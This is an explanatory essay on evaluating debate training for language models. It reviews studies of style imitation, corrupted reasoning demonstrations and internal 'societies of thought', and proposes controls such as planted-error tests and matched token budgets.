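This problem is older than debate training. By early 2023, several teams had fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that their models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. In a blind comparison on 255 new prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated around 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

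The same training made the models worse at factual questions with an answer key. The 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20% to 15% on Natural Questions, a set of questions about facts in Wikipedia, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

The models had learned to imitate ChatGPT's writing style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model also did so 13% of the time before training and 81% after. GPT-4 rated the tone as authoritative in 57% of answers before training and 98% after. One answer about reinforcement learning had the same opening summary, list and closing paragraph as ChatGPT's, but was completely wrong. GPT-4 was no more reliable as a rater than the crowd workers, since its ratings followed the same pattern.

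Imitation did work on a narrow task, where training the same model on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions raised its score from 20% to 27%. By analogy, a model that imitates debate transcripts may improve on the kind of question debated but learn only the style of argument for other questions.

### Wrong content, intact structure

Learning the form of reasoning can also make a model more accurate. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, started with 4,618 correct solutions to maths problems, written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. These long solutions include false starts, checks and changes of approach. The researchers damaged them in different ways and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. They also trained on solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

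| Solutions used for training | Average accuracy on four maths tests |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3% |
| Ending in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced by steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

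(The paper gives the first average as 56.7%, but the four scores it lists average 54.2%.)

Almost three quarters of the gain remained when every training solution ended in a wrong answer, but nearly all of it disappeared when correct steps were in the wrong order.

The small differences in the table mean little, partly because two of the four tests have only 30 and 40 problems. The score was 63.0% after removing all the words such as "wait", 65.9% after removing half of them, and 62.3% after removing a fifth. These scores don't consistently rise or fall as more of the words are removed, so the words don't explain the differences. The ten-point drop from shuffling is much stronger evidence than the three-point drop from wrong answers.

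The structure of these solutions is more than style. A check has to come after the claim it checks, and a solution with a wrong final answer may still consist mostly of sound steps. The wording is a better candidate for style, and it was neither necessary nor sufficient for better performance. After training on shuffled steps, the model began over 92% of its responses with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. After training on solutions with two thirds of their steps deleted, it used such words 45 times as often as before, but scored 53.5%, no better than the untrained model.

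*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that "wait" and "maybe" were common in the output of models trained on another model's solutions, but almost absent from that of a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. So a model can apparently learn to reason through hard problems without sounding as if it is arguing with itself.

Part of the gain that Li and colleagues measured may come from longer answers. The model trained on undamaged solutions wrote an average of 15,902 tokens per AIME problem, up from 825 before training. In a related test on olympiad problems, fine-tuned models did about as well as models without fine-tuning that were given 2 to 16 attempts, with the best attempt chosen using an answer key. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to make more attempts within a single response, which is useful, rather than to make each attempt better.

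So training on a debate transcript full of mistaken objections could still teach a model when to stop and check. Counting the objections in the model's output can't show whether it has learned this.

### Debate-like exchanges inside one model's reasoning

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that models trained only to get right answers come to simulate several speakers who question and contradict one another, and that this improves their reasoning. If so, training on debates would be a faster way to teach models a kind of reasoning that they develop through reinforcement learning anyway.

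Kim and colleagues collected models' reasoning on 8,262 problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro count four behaviours: asking a question and answering it, shifting perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them. The comparison adjusted for the problem and the length of the reasoning. The share of responses with repeated questions and answers was 34.5 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. For conflict between perspectives, the behaviour most like debate, they report a significant increase only for their other pair of models, where the share was 29.3 points higher for QwQ-32B than for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

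Gemini's counts agreed reasonably well with a human rater's, with reliability scores from 0.63 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Gemini could also estimate the number of speakers in 1,196 human debates with the names removed. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show how often Gemini would find several speakers in the notes of one person thinking alone. The definition of conflict also included phrases such as "Wait, that can't be right", which can be ordinary self-correction, so the counts can't distinguish it from internal debate.

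To test for causation, Kim and colleagues changed a model's internal activity while it worked. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into thousands of features, each tending to respond to a particular kind of text. One feature responded to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". The task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

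Strengthening the feature in a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Since the researchers changed only the feature, this is evidence that it affects accuracy. It is less clear whether accuracy rose because the feature is related to conversation. Kim and colleagues also strengthened 300 random features related to conversation and 300 that were not, and the conversational features did only 4.2 points better than the others. Most of the 27.7-point gain was therefore specific to the feature they had chosen.

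That feature also made the model check its results about six more times per response. Trying one combination after another works well in Countdown, so steering towards "Oh!" might help simply by making the model try again. The researchers adjusted their counts of behaviours for response length, but not the accuracy figures. In a statistical analysis, they attributed part of the gain to checking and similar habits, but the steering changed those habits and the conversational ones together, so the analysis can't establish which of them raised accuracy.

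Kim and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on Countdown, rewarding only right answers and correct format. Accuracy for the small base model Qwen2.5-3B rose from near zero to about 58%. The model also asked and answered more questions in its reasoning and showed more conflicts there, although the training didn't reward this. The link between these behaviors and accuracy is a correlation, because many other things about the model changed at the same time.

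Their most useful experiment for debate training compares two kinds of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. One used dialogues among two to four characters, and the other used monologues. Both sets of examples covered the same problems and reached correct answers.

| Model | Step of reinforcement learning | After dialogues | After monologues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
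| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

The examples caused this difference, but the dialogues and monologues differed in more than the number of speakers. In the sample dialogue, the characters reach 20 instead of 32 and start again, while the sample monologue goes straight to the solution and verifies it. Li and colleagues found that showing a solution with all the exploratory steps deleted taught nothing useful. A fair control would be a monologue with the same failed attempts and corrections as the dialogue. Qwen2.5-3B also eventually caught up without fine-tuning, so the dialogues gave that model a head start rather than a higher final score. Both models are small and the tasks were simple.

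Other studies of reasoning models suggest that much of their visible self-criticism changes nothing. *First Try Matters* (2025), which covers eight models, found that over 90% of the reflections after a first answer confirmed it, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that when DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after answering, it corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the format. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that mid-solution changes of direction are rare and generally go with lower accuracy. This doesn't prove that the changes do harm, because a model may change direction when its solution is already going wrong.

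These findings don't flatly contradict Kim and colleagues, because an objection raised before the first answer may shape that answer. But they mean researchers should count corrections rather than objections.

### What each test rules out

Several explanations can account for a higher score after debate training, and no single test excludes them all.

| Test | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
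| New problems with checkable answers | The model memorised answers, or only became more convincing |
| Equal numbers of tokens and answers | It writes more or has more attempts |
| Generous length limits and flexible marking | It learned to finish and to format its answers |
| Planted errors that it has to locate | It objects to everything |
| New wording with the same logic, and the reverse | It responds to how an argument sounds |
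| Judges that took no part in training | It learned one judge's weaknesses |
| Debate text removed | It needs the exchange in order to do better |

The first three tests are easy to run and have already changed how debate experiments are interpreted. Part of MACA's gain disappeared when the models had enough room to finish their answers, and in Arcadia Alignment's selection tests, extra thinking beat debate on formal proofs. Testing on new problems is not enough by itself to show better reasoning, because SPIRAL's game training raised maths scores mostly in base models that may have been learning to use abilities they already had.

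The trained and untrained models have to use the same number of tokens per question, and the competing training methods have to use the same number of practice responses. A debate-trained model can do better than the untrained model but no better than one trained with ordinary practice. In that case, debate practice worked, but ordinary practice would have worked just as well.

Testing whether a critic follows the reasoning works best with a pair of edits, one to a solution's wording and one to its logic. Suppose a solution says that a coat costs £80 after a 20% discount, so the original price was 80 ÷ 0.8, or £100. A wording edit could add "I am completely certain" or remove every connecting word, and a good critic's verdict should stay the same. A logic edit could keep the confident tone but add 20% of £80 to the sale price, which gives £96, and the verdict should change. A critic that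 changes its verdict only after the wording edit has learned to judge style rather than reasoning.

Researchers can have another model make the wording edits. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) includes prompts that tell a model to shorten a response or reduce its vocabulary without changing the meaning or correcting factual errors. Somebody still has to check the results, because the model may delete a necessary step when it shortens a proof.

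Researchers could apply the same edits to training data, as Li and colleagues did with solutions. One student would learn from the original debate transcripts, another from transcripts rewritten in plain prose, and a third from transcripts with the objections moved to places where they don't apply. If the first two students did equally well and the third did badly, the useful part of the transcripts would be their logic. If all three did equally well, the students would probably have learned little from the objections.

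A new judge helps only if it has different weaknesses from the old one, so an answer key is better where one exists. Removing the debate text is more informative than changing the judge. Taking other copies' answers out of the prompt shows whether the model has learned to reason better on its own. Deleting the model's own critique before it gives a verdict shows whether the critique affects the verdict. If the verdicts stay equally accurate, the critique may not be contributing to them, although the model could have done the same work internally.

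### A planted error

Finding a planted error is close to the skill that debate is supposed to teach. A test could start with 200 sound solutions and add one error to each of 100 of them. In the coat problem, the altered step would give £96, and the rest of the solution would have to use that figure. If the last line still said £100, a model could notice the mismatch without understanding percentages. The editor should also reword the other 100 solutions, so that a model can't identify the flawed ones by signs of editing.

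The model has to say whether each solution is sound and, if not, name the first wrong step. These invented figures compare an untrained model with two versions after different debate training:

| | Untrained | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty solutions rejected (of 100) | 60 | 90 | 80 |
| Faulty solutions with the right step named (of 100) | 45 | 46 | 72 |
| Sound solutions rejected (of 100) | 20 | 55 | 15 |
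| **Correct verdicts (of 200)** | 140 | 135 | 165 |

Version B has improved at the task itself, but version A would rank first on a test that used only faulty solutions and scored only the verdicts. Version A rejects 30 more faulty solutions than the untrained model but locates only one more error. It also rejects more than half of the sound solutions, much like the critics that Wells and colleagues trained to win debates.

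The model will locate some of the errors by luck. If each solution has five steps, a model that rejected 90 faulty solutions and named a step at random would be right about 18 times. Asking it to correct the step as well makes a lucky success much less likely.

Planted errors may be cruder than the ones models make on their own, so the test should include some real model errors labeled by people. It can also measure whether the model concedes to true objections and rejects false ones, if the model has to defend the solutions against a mixture of both.

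### Debates as a test

Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, propose using debate to distinguish reasoning from memory. They take a multiple-choice question and remove the wrong options. One model defends the official answer. The other is told that this answer is wrong and has to invent and defend an alternative. A judge that doesn't know the official answer picks a winner after two to five rounds. Every pair of models debates each question twice, switching roles the second time.

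As a check on the method, Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on the 50 test questions, which raised its accuracy on them from 50% to 82%. The fine-tuned model then won only 46% of its debates against the original, where equal ability would give 50%. Against the much stronger DeepSeek-V3, its win rate went from 17% to 16%.

Cao and Zhao conclude that the model debated worse. But each pair of models had only about 100 debates, from 50 questions in two roles. The first result therefore has a standard error of about five points, and the second is a difference of one debate. It is safer to conclude that a 32-point rise in accuracy brought no visible improvement in debate. That is still useful, because it shows that memorising answers does little to help a model on this test.

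The method resists them partly because the defender receives the official answer anyway. This makes it a poor test of debate training, because it doesn't measure whether a model can find the right answer, and half of each model's debates reward the model for arguing against that answer. A model trained to persuade judges could rise in the ranking without reasoning any better.

Six of seven judges ranked four debaters in the same order. This supports the claim that the method is consistent, but not that it is valid, since the judges could all favour the same persuasive style. The seventh judge, Mistral 7B, often failed to give a verdict in the required format. The program counted each such failure as a win for the official answer, and all four debaters finished with nearly equal scores.

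### Ratings of speeches

Model judges could also score arguments directly. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models with human raters on 631 opening speeches about topics such as genetic engineering. Fifteen people had scored each speech from 1 to 5 for how well it supported its side. Larger models generally ranked the speeches much as people did, and some agreed with individual raters as well as the raters agreed with one another. But stronger models gave lower scores, especially to text from older systems. Qwen-72B gave GPT-2's speeches an average of about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did.

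The five best model judges all rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of expert human debaters. Sternlicht and colleagues had no human ratings of the new speeches, and they point out that style may explain the result. The human speeches were transcripts of recordings, while GPT-4.1 wrote tidy paragraphs with an introduction, three arguments and a summary.

The rating scale combines relevance, style, factual accuracy and strength of argument in one number, so it can't show which improved. It also covers only opening speeches, which are given before anyone has raised an objection. Agreement with human raters is a reasonable measure of whether a speech would please an audience, but Gudibande and colleagues found that the audience may not notice when the content is wrong.

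### Reasoning scores and market returns

Another approach is to score reasoning against a list of criteria and see whether the scores predict results. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026) had copies of GPT-5 mini use historical data to debate how to invest in a set of stocks. The copies played roles such as specialist in company value or in price patterns. GPT-5 scored their reasoning from 0 to 1 on logic, evidence, attention to alternatives and claims about causes. The researchers then calculated how the portfolio would have performed over the next quarter.

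Over 210 runs, the reasoning score barely correlated with the return (0.03) or with the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk (0.07). More detailed prompts raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.84 without consistently improving returns. Those prompts described what the scoring criteria rewarded, so part of the increase may only reflect the copies following instructions on how to present an argument. Huang, Alrassan and colleagues say that the score measures whether an argument is well structured, not whether its conclusion is true.

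Their result is a good reason not to treat such scores as a measure of sound judgement, but it is weak evidence that better reasoning doesn't help. Market returns are a very noisy test of reasoning. A well-argued investment can lose money because of unpredictable news, and prices already largely reflect public information. The models might also have memorised which stocks had done well from their training data.

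The reasoning scores hardly varied either, with a standard deviation of 0.02 over the 210 runs, while the quarterly returns had a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points. The runs also covered only 35 combinations of quarter and stocks, so many shared the same market movements. Comparing runs on the same combination removes some of this noise, and the correlation was still about zero. But such small differences in reasoning could hardly have had a visible effect. Huang, Alrassan and colleagues estimate that some financial measures might need thousands of scenarios. A few hundred mathematics problems with planted errors would give a clearer answer for much less money.
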